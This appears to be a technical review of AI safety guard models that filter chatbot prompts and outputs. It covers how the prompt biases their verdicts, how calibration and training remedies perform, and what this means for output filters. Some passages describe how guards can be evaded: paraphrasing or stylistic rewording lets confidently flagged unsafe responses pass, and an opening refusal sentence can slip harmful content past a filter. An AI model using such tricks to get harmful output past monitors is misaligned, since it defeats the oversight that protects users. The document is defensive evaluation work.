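The number of alarming words can matter as well as their position. Lek and colleagues ran the guards on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injections. Granite Guardian wrongly flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5%, and WildGuard's from 0.9% to 2.7%. Each group has only about 113 prompts, so WildGuard's increase is two extra false alarms.

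### Revealing a prompt step by step

In another experiment, Lek and colleagues revealed each XSTest prompt to the guards a tenth at a time, from left to right, and recomputed the probability of "unsafe" at every step. Most guards' scores often jumped from low to nearly 1 when a short, alarming fragment appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's rose more gradually. In one example, the fragment was "credit card details", and moving it elsewhere in the request could reverse a guard's decision.

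Lek and colleagues regard the jumps as a sign that guards react to fragments instead of the whole text, but a sudden jump isn't always a mistake. "How do I kill a" could continue with "process" or "person", and a good guard's score should change sharply at the last word. The reversal in the credit-card example is better evidence of a fault, provided the reordered request still means the same thing.

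Guards that usually receive complete prompts rarely have to score partial text, but a filter that checks the main model's answer as it is written does so routinely. If the filter's score jumps too early, it could stop a harmless answer halfway through. This experiment did not test that risk, because it revealed only prompts, not responses.

### Rewording the response

Rewording a response can change a guard's verdict even when the meaning stays roughly the same. In an example from *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), one guard gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 0.98 probability of being safe, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. The second refusal contains the word "unsafe", which on its own moved several guards towards an unsafe verdict in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

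In the main experiment, Pinneri and Louizos had a small language model answer prompts from ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset, and then paraphrase its answers. Six guards scored the originals and the paraphrases. The table shows the share of original responses for which at least one paraphrase changed the label, grouped by the original's probability of being safe.

| Guard | Original at most 0.25 | Between 0.25 and 0.75 | At least 0.75 |
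|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.6% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.5% |

Ordinary rewording almost never led a guard to call a clearly safe response unsafe. But for between 36% and 75% of the responses that a guard had confidently called unsafe, at least one paraphrase passed as safe. An output filter can therefore miss an unsafe response because of how it is phrased.

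These rates probably overstate how often a single paraphrase changes a verdict, because a set counts as flipped if even one label in it changes, and larger sets have more chances to flip. The unsafe group also seems to be small. ShieldGemma 2B's 53.12% would match 17 flips among 32 responses, so the order of the guards in that column is uncertain.

The paraphrases are a more serious weakness, because the same small model wrote them and decided which ones kept the original meaning. On a standard set of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs it accepted met Pinneri and Louizos's similarity cutoff. A stricter filter based on the model's confidence raised this to about 92%, but found only 6.5% of the genuine matches.

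Some published rewordings change the meaning. When "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", the predicted probability that it was safe rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The first sentence could be about excluding people from a country, while the second sounds like advice on computer security, so a guard should be able to score them differently.

Pinneri and Louizos also wrote and checked two sets of 15 to 18 replies by hand, one of refusals and one of agreements. The guards' scores still varied within each set, so faulty paraphrases can't explain all of the sensitivity. The refusals are the better test because a plain refusal is safe after any prompt, while the safety of an agreement depends on what it agrees with.

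Stranger styles, which users can ask chatbots to adopt, changed more of the safe verdicts. When the paraphrases imitated Shakespeare, legal language, melodrama or pirate talk, the flip rate for clearly safe responses rose from 0.3% to 6.5% for the larger Llama Guard 3, and from 0.8% to 49.4% for the smaller Granite Guardian.

### Comparing two responses

Researchers often use a general-purpose model to decide which of two responses is safer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 such judges on 2,303 pairs of responses to safety-related prompts. In one experiment, they added "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" to the start of a response and left the rest unchanged, so any harmful content was still there in full.

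In the first of two tests, the judge compared a response with a copy that had the apology added, so the right answer was a tie. The score is the apologetic copy's share of wins minus its share of losses. In the second, the judge compared responses from two different models, and the researchers measured how far one model's win rate moved when all its responses began with the apology. They also changed the order of the responses in both tests. The table shows results for six of the judges. A positive number means the judge favoured the apology or the response in first place.

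| Judge | Same response: apology | Same response: position | Two models: apology | Two models: position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 5 | 15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 0 | 13 | −15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | −11 | 10 | −29 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 64 | 12 | 4 |
| Command R | −49 | −36 | −8 | 0 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 0 | 1 | 13 |

GPT-4 Turbo's score of 97 means that it almost always preferred the apologetic copy, but the preference may have been slight, since even a slight preference can decide every comparison between otherwise identical texts. In the second test, which is closer to actual use, the apology moved win rates by at most 15 points. Position moved them by up to 29 points, and different judges favoured different positions.

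Random variation can't account for shifts of this size. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant repeated the same comparisons, up to 5.7% of a judge's individual votes changed, but overall win rates moved by less than 1 point. Making a response longer without changing its meaning also had little effect, at most 2 points in the second test. Adding a fake source lowered a response's win rate by as much as 8 points.

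Larger judges agreed with human annotators more often than smaller ones in most model families, but they weren't consistently harder to sway. A majority vote of three judges reduced the effects of the apology and the order but didn't remove them. Two of the three judges were chosen partly because they favoured opposite positions.

The position effect has no exact counterpart in a guard that scores one response at a time. The apology effect might have one, because filters also receive responses that open with a refusal and then comply. If refusals are always safe in its training data, a guard could become more likely to label a response safe when it opens with an apology. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did not test dedicated guards, and their judges date from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the effect in current filters is unknown.

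## Can recalibrating the scores remove the bias?

Standard recalibration can't remove the prompt's influence, because it adjusts every score by the same rule, whatever the prompt. It can still make a guard's probabilities more accurate on average. A correction that varies with the prompt could in principle remove much of the bias, but nobody appears to have tested one on a guard model.

### Measuring calibration

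A guard is well calibrated if about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Confidence here means the probability of the chosen verdict, so with two options it is never below 50%. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts *N* verdicts into *M* bins by confidence, then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

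Here |*B*ₘ| is the number of verdicts in bin *m*, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average confidence. Liu and colleagues use 15 bins.

Suppose a guard gives 80 verdicts with 95% confidence, of which 68 (85%) are right, and 20 with 60% confidence, of which 12 (60%) are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 10 points in the first group and equals it in the second, so the ECE is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 points.

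A guard can have a low ECE without judging the response. In the earlier example, the guard that copies the prompt's label was right on 90 of the 100 pairs, so its ECE would be zero if it gave every verdict with 90% confidence. Among real guards, WildGuard has a lower average ECE than NemoGuard (6.9% versus 8.6%) on the three response datasets used by Lek and colleagues, yet the prompt swayed WildGuard far more in the matched-pair test.

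### Three corrections applied after training

All three corrections are easiest to write in log-odds. For a guard with two verdicts, the log-odds of "unsafe" are the gap between the two logits:

$$\ell = z_{\text{unsafe}}-z_{\text{safe}}=\log\frac{p(\text{unsafe})}{p(\text{safe})}$$

At the usual threshold of 0.5, the verdict is "unsafe" when ℓ is above zero.

**Temperature scaling** divides the log-odds by a positive number *T*:

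$$\ell' = \frac{\ell}{T}$$

A *T* above 1 makes the guard less confident. If the logits for "unsafe" and "safe" are 3 and 1, the probability of "unsafe" is 0.88, and a *T* of 2 lowers it to 0.73. Choosing *T* requires labelled examples. Liu and colleagues fitted it on XSTest because that dataset is small, then used the same value for the other datasets.

**Contextual calibration** divides each probability by the guard's output on an input with no content, then rescales. In log-odds, this is a subtraction:

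$$\ell' = \ell-\ell_{\text{blank}}$$

This recalibration needs no labelled data, only a content-free input, but the result depends on which input the researcher picks. Liu and colleagues used a space as the input. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) replaces the usual "N/A" with random words from the texts being classified, and *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) criticizes the "N/A" estimate as too heuristic.

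**Batch calibration** uses the guard's average output over a batch of real, unlabelled inputs instead:

$$\ell' = \ell-\log\frac{\bar p(\text{unsafe})}{\bar p(\text{safe})}$$

Batch calibration treats any lopsided average as bias, even if most of the batch really is safe. Only 16.5% of the responses in WildGuardTest are unsafe, so a perfectly calibrated guard would give "unsafe" an average probability of 16.5%. Batch calibration would then make the guard flag every response it had scored above 16.5%. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026), which describes a system that removes only part of the average, warns that the method lowers accuracy when the mix of labels is extreme.

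### Results for response classification

Liu and colleagues applied each correction to nine guards. The table gives the average ECE, in percent, over responses from BeaverTails, SafeRLHF, HarmBench and WildGuardTest.

| Guard | Uncorrected | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 | 20.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 | 23.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 | 23.7 |
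| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 | 23.3 |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 22.1 |
| HarmBench (Llama) | 28.0 | 26.2 | 38.4 | 27.6 |
| HarmBench (Mistral) | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 | 19.0 |
| MD-Judge | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 | 14.6 |
| WildGuard | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 18.6 |

Temperature scaling lowered the average for eight of the nine guards, batch calibration for five and contextual calibration for two. The gains from temperature scaling were modest and uneven. For Llama Guard 2 and 3, nearly all the improvement came from the HarmBench responses.

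A temperature works better when fitted on data similar to the test data. Llama Guard 3's expected calibration error (ECE) on the WildGuardTest responses was 11.1% before scaling. A temperature fitted on XSTest raised it to 13.0%, while one fitted on 100 examples from WildGuard's training data lowered it to 8.6%.

Contextual calibration did much better on prompts, where it lowered the average ECE of five of the six guards tested. Liu and colleagues suggest that it works poorly on responses because a prompt and response together run to several sentences, which makes the bias hard to estimate from a blank input. The problem seems to be more specific to guards that rate a wholly blank exchange as very likely safe. Five guards gave it a probability of "safe" of 89% or more, and contextual calibration raised the ECE of all five, by 7 to 22 points. It changed the ECE of the other four by between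 −7 and +2 points.

Contextual calibration assumes that a content-free input should score 50% and that any deviation is bias. But a blank response is safe, so a guard that is 99% confident of this is right. The method treats that confidence as an error and shifts the scores of all other responses towards "unsafe" to compensate. For Llama Guard 3, this lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 32.3% to 21.9% on BeaverTails, where the guard had missed 46% of the unsafe responses. It raised ECE from 27.2% to 39.7% on the HarmBench responses, where the guard had already wrongly flagged 35% of the safe ones.

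Studies from 2026 also found that recalibration improves probabilities, though the best method was not always the same. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), scaling with a single temperature cut the ECE of a guard for images and text from 4.3% to 1.5%. The same paper describes a guard that reasons before its verdict and puts 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, which leaves almost no range for choosing a threshold. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested a small guard on records of AI agents' actions and on custom policies. Its average ECE was about 30% without calibration, 18.5% with temperature scaling and 15.3% with contextual calibration, while its F1 hardly changed.

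### Why a fixed correction leaves the bias in place

The three corrections are all special cases of one formula, with a shift *b* and a scale *T* that stay the same for every exchange:

$$\ell'=\frac{\ell-b}{T}$$

Temperature scaling sets *b* to zero, and the other two methods set *T* to 1. Platt scaling, an older method that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) compares with temperature scaling, learns both *T* and *b* from labelled data.

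Now take one response and attach it first to an unsafe prompt, then to a safe one. After the correction, the difference between the two scores is

$$\ell'_{\text{unsafe prompt}}-\ell'_{\text{safe prompt}}=\frac{\ell_{\text{unsafe prompt}}-\ell_{\text{safe prompt}}}{T}$$

The shift *b* cancels out, so it cannot reduce the prompt's effect on the log-odds. The scale reduces the effects of the prompt and the response by the same factor, so the prompt matters as much relative to the response as before.

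As an illustration, the table applies two corrections to Llama Guard 3's average scores for blank responses, treating each average as a single score. Contextual calibration here uses the guard's output when both the prompt and the response are blank, which is 98.8% "safe".

| Correction | "Safe" after a safe prompt | "Safe" after an unsafe prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 16.4% |
| Contextual calibration | 2.0% | 0.2% |
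| Temperature of 10 | 51.3% | 45.9% |

Contextual calibration shrinks the gap from 46.5 points to less than 2, but only because the guard now blocks both blank responses. The odds of "safe" are still about nine times higher after the safe prompt. Shifting the scores the other way could let both blank responses through, but that would be the same as raising the threshold for "unsafe" from 0.5 to about 0.84, so the guard would miss more harmful responses.

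The temperature of 10 also narrows the gap, but the guard still passes one blank and blocks the other. Temperature scaling divides every log-odds value by the same positive number, so it can't change a two-way verdict at the 0.5 threshold or the order of the scores.

Hu measured how much temperature scaling can improve calibration. For each of six general-purpose models, Hu fitted one temperature on half of the Safety-Flag items and tested it on the other half, repeating this over 20 random splits. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decisions.

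Llama-3.1-8B had the highest temperature. Calibration reduced its expected calibration error from 36.8% to 11.8%, but the model still flagged 85% of the harmless items. It was right on only 54% of the items, so calibration mostly lowered its confidence to match that accuracy.

### Subtracting the score for a blank response

To remove a bias that varies with the prompt, the correction has to vary with the prompt too. The following untested method illustrates how that could work on a guard.

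In log-odds, Bayes' rule makes the guard's score a sum of the prompt's contribution, *a*, and the logarithm of *L*, the factor for the evidence in the response:

$$\ell(\text{prompt, response})=a(\text{prompt})+\log L(\text{response, prompt})$$

Running the guard again on the same prompt with a blank response gives *a*(prompt) + *c*, where *c* is the guard's reaction to the blank itself. If *c* is the same for every prompt, subtracting the second score from the first removes *a*:

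$$\ell(\text{prompt, response})-\ell(\text{prompt, blank})=\log L(\text{response, prompt})-c$$

The guard still receives the prompt along with the response, so it can use the prompt to interpret a bare "yes". The subtraction removes only the part of the score that the guard would have given to the prompt alone.

The next table shows probabilities of "unsafe", starting from Llama Guard 3's average scores for a blank response. The other two responses are hypothetical. Each multiplies the blank response's odds of "unsafe" by its own factor, which is the same for both prompts.

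| Response | Odds relative to a blank | After an unsafe prompt | After a safe prompt | Corrected, after either prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blank | 1 | 84% | 37% | 50% |
| A mildly reassuring answer | 1/5 | 50.5% | 11% | 17% |
| Instructions for a crime | 20 | 99% | 92% | 95% |

Without the correction, the guard flags the reassuring answer after the unsafe prompt but not after the safe one. With the correction, the answer passes after both prompts, and the instructions still score above the threshold. The blank response scores exactly 50%, which is too high for something harmless, so an operator would need to choose a new threshold using labelled examples. The correction gives every blank response the same score by construction, so the blank-response test can't show whether the method works, but a matched-pair test with real responses could.

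The main risk is overcorrection. The formula assumes that the prompt adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the response contains. If a guard relies heavily on the prompt when the response is blank but less when the response has clear content, subtracting the full blank score corrects too much, and the guard will miss more harmful responses after unsafe prompts. Subtracting only a fraction of the blank score would limit this, but finding the right fraction would require labelled data. The method also discards useful information, since harmful responses are more common after malicious prompts.

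The method could add little computation. It requires a second score for every exchange, but that score depends only on the prompt, so the guard could compute it while the main model is still generating its response. A guard that reads from left to right could also reuse its computation on the prompt and process only the short closing instruction again. However, the operator needs access to the guard's logits or probabilities, which rules out services that return only a verdict.

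### The closest test so far

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) tested corrections of this type on two other tasks. One was to judge whether a solution to a math problem was correct, given an input that ended with a person's opinion of the solution. The other was to decide from a biography whether someone was an attorney or a paralegal. The researchers trained six models on data in which the opinion, or the gender of the person in the biography, strongly predicted the right answer. They then tested the models on data where this relationship still held and on data where it was reversed.

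For the math task, the content-free input kept the problem and the opinion but replaced the solution with "[solution omitted]", which is much like keeping a prompt and blanking the response. The table shows average AUROC for models trained only to predict the answer, as most guards are.

| Correction | Math, reversed | Math, unchanged | Occupation, reversed | Occupation, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
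| None | 0.077 | 0.964 | 0.378 | 0.992 |
| Contextual, one for all inputs | 0.077 | 0.964 | 0.378 | 0.992 |
| Contextual, specific to the opinion or gender | 0.430 | 0.820 | 0.890 | 0.938 |
| Average over edited inputs | 0.676 | 0.676 | 0.945 | 0.945 |

The fixed correction left every AUROC unchanged because a constant shift can't reorder the scores. The specific correction worked well for occupations, but on the math task it removed only part of the bias, and the models still ranked solutions worse than chance. This correction also lowered AUROC from 0.964 to 0.820 where the opinion was a reliable clue. It could similarly lower a guard's AUROC on ordinary traffic, where the prompt is a useful though weaker clue.

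Averaging did better on the reversed data. For the math task, Matton and colleagues gave the model the same solution with each of three opinions (correct, incorrect and unsure) and averaged the results, just as one can average over both orders of the answer letters. A guard could similarly score the response after a harmful and a harmless version of the prompt, and average the two scores. This is harder to justify because changing the prompt can change whether the response is safe, whereas a person's opinion doesn't affect whether a math solution is correct.

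## Which designs and training methods keep the verdict on the response?

Training a guard on both a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt looks like the most promising remedy. Scoring the response's own words under each label also seems to help, but using separate templates for prompts and responses isn't enough. The evidence is limited because nobody appears to have published a matched-pair test of the same guard before and after any of these changes.

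### Separate templates

Lek and colleagues credit separate templates for the near-zero shifts of ShieldGemma and NemoGuard. The guards' own documentation gives little support for this.

Google's *ShieldGemma* words its guidelines differently for prompts and responses, though it still receives the prompt when judging a response. In its model card, a guideline for labelling prompts begins "The prompt shall not contain or seek generation of", while one for labelling responses begins "The chatbot shall not generate". The version from Ollama, a tool for running models on one's own computer, also describes the task as judging "an AI response to a prompt".

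NVIDIA's model card confirms that NemoGuard uses one template for both tasks, rating "User Safety" and then "Response Safety". NVIDIA contrasts this with earlier guards, which needed a separate instruction for each task. NVIDIA's *Prompt Templates* gives the same format for a related guard. So template separation can't explain NemoGuard's result unless Lek and colleagues used their own template.

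The table compares five guards' templates with their results on the matched pairs.

| Guard | Templates for the two tasks | What points the guard to the response | Rise in "unsafe" verdicts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | separate | a guideline about what "the chatbot" may generate | 0.0 |
| NemoGuard | shared | a "Response Safety" field in the answer | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | separate, with nearly the same text | the role word "Agent" and "ONLY THE LAST" | 13.2 |
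| WildGuard | shared | a "harmful response" field in the answer | 30.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | separate | its own instruction, with criteria for refusals | 42.4 |

Guards with separate templates for judging prompts and responses had both the smallest and the largest shifts. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes separate instructions for the two tasks, with a line on whether the reply is a refusal required only when judging responses. Neither the separate instructions nor the added line kept the guard's verdict on the response.

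ShieldGemma's result of zero is also weak evidence if it comes from the smallest version. That version had an F1 of 25.2 on BeaverTails at the 0.5 threshold, so it caught only about 15% of the unsafe responses.

A template can't make up for missing training either. According to NVIDIA's model card, an older guard, *Aegis AI Content Safety LlamaGuard Defensive 1.0*, was trained only to classify prompts, even though the card includes a template for classifying responses. The annotators had labelled whole dialogues, so the training data had no separate response labels.

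Separate templates take little work to add, although an operator who wants both labels has to call the guard twice. Researchers could measure their effect by training two copies of one guard on the same examples, one with a shared template and one with separate templates, and running both on the same matched pairs.

### Scoring the response under each label

LLaDA-Guard classifies a response by comparing how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each help it predict the words of the response, rather than by predicting a verdict word. Lek and colleagues built it on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a masked diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text using the words on both sides.

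1. The guard takes the prompt, the response and the label "unsafe", and hides a random 15% of the response's tokens.
2. It computes the log-probability of each hidden token, adds these up, and scales the sum to the length of the whole response.
3. It repeats this with two more random selections of tokens and averages the three results.
4. It does the same with the label "safe".
5. It subtracts the "safe" average from the "unsafe" average. If the difference is positive, the verdict is "unsafe".

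For a response of *n* tokens, with *m* of them hidden in each of three random selections *H*₁ to *H*₃, the estimate for a label *y* is

$$\hat\ell(y)=\frac{n}{3m}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\;\sum_{t\in H_j}\log p(t\mid \text{prompt, unhidden words},\,y)$$

The score and the probability are then

$$s=\hat\ell(\text{unsafe})-\hat\ell(\text{safe}),\qquad p(\text{unsafe})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Suppose a response has 100 tokens and the guard hides 15 of them. Their log-probabilities add up to −30.0 with the label "unsafe" and −30.3 with "safe". Scaled to all 100 tokens, the sums become −200 and −202, so *s* is 2 and the probability of "unsafe" is 0.88.

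The guard takes the prompt as input under both labels but scores only the response's words. If a question about tigers makes the word "zoo" more likely by the same factor under both labels, the effect cancels in the subtraction. The prompt can still change the score when it changes what a safe or unsafe response would look like, as it should when the response is only "yes".

The training loss has two parts:

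$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p(\text{correct label})-\lambda\,\hat\ell(\text{correct label})$$

The first part pushes the two estimates apart in the right direction. On its own, it would allow the guard to predict the response badly under both labels, as long as the difference had the right sign. The second part, weighted by λ, therefore rewards the guard for predicting the response well under its correct label.

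The first part still rewards the guard for using any link between unsafe prompts and unsafe responses in the training data. About 71% of LLaDA-Guard's 40,000 training examples came from Aegis 2.0, whose labelling rules never allow the response to a safe prompt to be labelled unsafe. This may be why unsafe prompts still raised its rate of "unsafe" verdicts by 6 points.

To isolate the scoring method, Lek and colleagues used the same weights to predict the verdict word directly. Scoring the response's words instead raised F1 by 0.088 on BeaverTails (from 0.734 to 0.822) and by 0.077 on the XSTest responses (from 0.851 to 0.928), but by at most 0.019 on three sets of prompts. The ablation table lists 0.833 for BeaverTails, but the gain it reports and the main results both give 0.822.

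Part of the gain on responses comes from where the scores fall relative to the threshold. On BeaverTails, AUPRC rose by only 0.019, so the ranking improved much less than F1. The comparison also favors the new method, because Lek and colleagues trained the weights for it.

LLaDA-Guard is about as accurate as the best of the other guards. Its average F1 over six datasets is 84.91, against 84.83 for WildGuard. On the three response datasets alone, WildGuard averages 90.4 and LLaDA-Guard 89.3. The reasons to use LLaDA-Guard for output filtering are therefore its smaller shift and better-calibrated probabilities.

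The method needs six passes per verdict, three for each label, while an ordinary guard needs one. The passes can run in parallel, but Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the extra computation can be a problem for a busy filter. For each label, three selections of 15% score at most 45% of the response, and the remaining words serve only as context. Because the guard uses words on both sides of each gap, a filter that checks a response while the main model is writing it would have to rescore earlier text as new text arrives.

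### Training on two responses to the same prompt

Labelling responses correctly doesn't by itself prevent a guard from relying on the prompt. HaloGuard 2.0, a guard with 0.8 billion parameters, has 478,532 training responses, each labelled on its own content and never with a label copied from the prompt. The first version of the guard still relied heavily on the prompt.

The problem arose because 98% of the unsafe responses in this guard's training data were harmful from the first token. The guard gives a verdict at every token, so training rewarded it for an "unsafe" verdict at an opening word such as "Sure", when only the prompt could justify one.

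*HaloGuard 2.0* reports a test that keeps the prompt fixed and changes the response, the reverse of the matched-pair test. Each of 332 prompts came with a safe response and a similar one that turned harmful partway through. The first version flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both responses in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%, and it never flagged only the safe one.

The response had some influence on the guard's verdicts, because the guard separated about 46 pairs, always in the right direction, and a guard that used only the prompt would have separated none. The developers therefore go too far when they infer from the missing reversals that the guard was deciding on the prompt. The timing of the alarms is better evidence that it relied on the prompt. On the unsafe twins, the median first alarm came 40 tokens before the harm began. In a later version, the average score at the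 first token was already 0.59 for safe responses that the guard went on to flag, and 0.24 for those it let through.

The developers then wrote 106,043 corrective responses. Every safe response is paired with an unsafe one that answers the same prompt with similar vocabulary and length, so a model can't infer the label from the prompt or the topic. About half of the unsafe responses begin with safe text, such as a caveat or a refusal, and turn harmful later.

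Several other approaches failed. The F1 scores in the table are averages over six response benchmarks, and some come from earlier rounds of the corrective data.

| What the developers tried | Result |
|---|---|
| Relabelling 19,033 borderline responses as safe, without unsafe twins | half the false-alarm rate, but recall down 17 points |
| Using different models to write the safe and unsafe twins | 88% of twin pairs correct, but F1 up only 0.16 points |
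| Fine-tuning the first version on the corrective data alone | F1 of 69.1, against 72.8 before |
| Retraining from scratch on all the data | F1 of 70.7 |
| Averaging the weights of the first version and the fine-tuned copy | F1 of 83.6 in the final round |

Tests of this kind can mislead when a different model writes each twin, because a guard can learn to recognize the models' writing styles. The developers suspect that this partly explains the 88% result. In the final data, the same model wrote both twins.

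The released guard averages the two sets of weights equally. Compared with the first version, it made 38% fewer false alarms on the benchmarks, and its miss rate fell from 30.2% to 19.5%. F1 rose most on XSTest and WildGuardTest, which contain many safe responses to alarming prompts. On WildGuardTest, the false-alarm rate fell from 14.1% to 4.9%, while the miss rate rose slightly, from 28.7% to 30.1%. One would expect this pattern if the guard relied less on the prompt.

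The 83.6 is probably somewhat inflated, because the developers used the guard's errors on these same six benchmarks to design the corrective data, although they kept the benchmark items out of it. They also checked the thresholds on held-out halves of the benchmarks and got 83.3, but that check doesn't correct for how the data was designed.

Averaging also undid part of the correction. In an earlier round, the fine-tuned copy caught 72.6% of the harm that began partway through a response, while the averaged guard caught 47.6%. The developers accepted this because the averaged guard had a higher F1 (81.0 against 76.3). They don't report how many twin pairs the released guard gets right.

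The training does not increase the compute needed for each verdict. Fine-tuning took about an hour on two GPUs, so most of the work is in writing and checking the twins.

Other work supports training on pairs, but its only evidence is accuracy figures. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) trained a judge built on Qwen3-8B to label single responses and to pick the right response from each pair. To make the pairs, one language model wrote a second response with the opposite label for each query. Another model compared the two responses in both orders, and the pair entered the training data only if both comparisons confirmed the labels.

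Adding the pairs raised F1 from 88.6 to 89.6 for the "safety leakage" safety criterion and from 89.4 to 91.3 for "criminality". The best way to combine pairs with ordinary data is unsettled. Training on everything together worked better here than merging separately trained models, but for HaloGuard it scored below the first version.

Training on pairs of prompts doesn't seem to be enough to keep a guard's verdict on the response. To stop Qwen3Guard from associating ordinary words with harm, its developers paired unsafe prompts with similar safe ones, such as "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake". They describe no such pairs for responses, and Qwen3Guard is the guard with the largest shift.

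Nobody appears to have trained a guard on examples in the format of the matched-pair test, where the same response follows a safe prompt and an unsafe one and has the same label both times. Such examples would directly penalize a guard for changing its verdict with the prompt. Refusals and self-contained explanations would suit this training because they stay safe after almost any prompt.

Hiding the prompt in some training examples would also force a guard to use the response, though the guard could then learn to ignore context it sometimes needs. Mishra and colleagues always showed the prompt when they fine-tuned guards on response labels, so we can't tell from their accuracy gains what hiding it would do.

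### Overriding the verdict on refusals

GLiGuard, a small guard with 0.3 billion parameters, detects refusals separately from harm and labels every detected refusal "safe". This fixed rule prevents a common false alarm, in which a guard blocks an AI model's refusal because the prompt was harmful, such as a question about how to steal a tiger. The rule adds almost no computation, because GLiGuard produces both labels in one pass. It doesn't prevent false alarms on safe answers that aren't refusals, such as an explanation of the laws on tiger ownership, or help the guard catch harmful responses to harmless prompts.

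The main risk is a response that declines in its first sentence and then gives the instructions anyway. GLiGuard must label such a response either a refusal or compliance, and under the refusal label, the harmful text passes. In HaloGuard's first training set, 7% of responses partly refused and partly complied. A single sentence of refusal at the start could get a harmful response past one earlier version of HaloGuard, even though that version had no rule that refusals pass.

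*GLiGuard* doesn't measure the effect of the refusal rule. Its ablation for responses tests only a different override, which changes a verdict to "unsafe" when the guard detects a category of harm. According to the appendix, the extra tasks never change an "unsafe" verdict to "safe". This contradicts the refusal rule, so it is unclear whether the published scores include it. GLiGuard averages 82.7 F1 on responses but scores 74.3 on XSTest, where WildGuard scores 94.7.

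A more cautious version would apply the rule only when the guard finds no category of harm in the response. Operators could also add a refusal rule to WildGuard or Qwen3Guard, which already label refusals. How much this would help depends on how many of these guards' prompt-driven false alarms occur on refusals, which Lek and colleagues don't report.

### Evidence on prompt influence and on accuracy

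Only some of these remedies have results that bear on the prompt's influence, and none of those results isolates the remedy from other differences.

| Remedy | Evidence on the prompt's influence | Evidence on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate templates | matched pairs across different guards, with no consistent pattern | none that isolates the template |
| Scoring the response under each label | a 6-point shift for LLaDA-Guard, with no result for its direct version | F1 up 0.088 and 0.077 with the same weights |
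| Twin responses, HaloGuard 2.0 | 13.9% to 88% of twin pairs correct in an early version, possibly helped by writing style | F1 up from 72.8 to 83.6 |
| Paired responses, Zangooei and colleagues | none | F1 up 1.0 and 1.9 points on two safety criteria |
| Refusal rule, GLiGuard | none | none that isolates the rule |

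## What does this mean for filters on model output?

The Llama Guard 4 model card on NVIDIA's site notes that an output filter gives the main model a chance to answer an unsafe prompt safely. A guard that bases its verdict on the prompt removes this advantage, because it also blocks refusals and safe answers when the prompt looks harmful.

When a filter blocks a safe response, the harm depends on what the response said. If the main model declined to help steal a tiger, replacing its refusal with the filter's fixed refusal does little harm. Blocking does more harm if the model gave a helpline number to someone who mentioned suicide, or explained the laws on tiger ownership to someone who asked about stealing one.

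### How many safe responses would the filter block?

This illustration combines two unrelated datasets. Suppose a filter checks 1,000 responses to harmful-looking prompts, and 930 of them are safe, which is the rate Mishra and colleagues found. The table applies the shifts from the matched-pair test by Lek and colleagues to those 930.

| Guard | Rise in "unsafe" verdicts (points) | Extra safe responses blocked, of 930 |
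|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 42.4 | 394 |
| WildGuard | 30.8 | 286 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.8 | 193 |
| NemoGuard | 0.4 | 4 |

Even if Qwen3Guard caught all 70 harmful responses, they would make up at most 15% of what it blocked. For NemoGuard, the share could be as high as 95%.

The real numbers depend heavily on the main model. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, used a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that answered 73% of 720 harmful prompts. They read 40 of those answers and judged 34 harmful. At those rates, about 380 of every 1,000 responses would be safe, and a 42.4-point rise would block about 160 more of them.

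The illustration probably also overstates the loss for models that mostly refuse. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,040 responses from two Llama chat models to harmful requests, each with an attack string added. About 93% of the responses contained a refusal phrase. One of the researchers labelled 992 responses as not harmful, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 20 of these, or 2%. At that rate it would block 19 of the 930 safe responses, rather than the 193 in the table.

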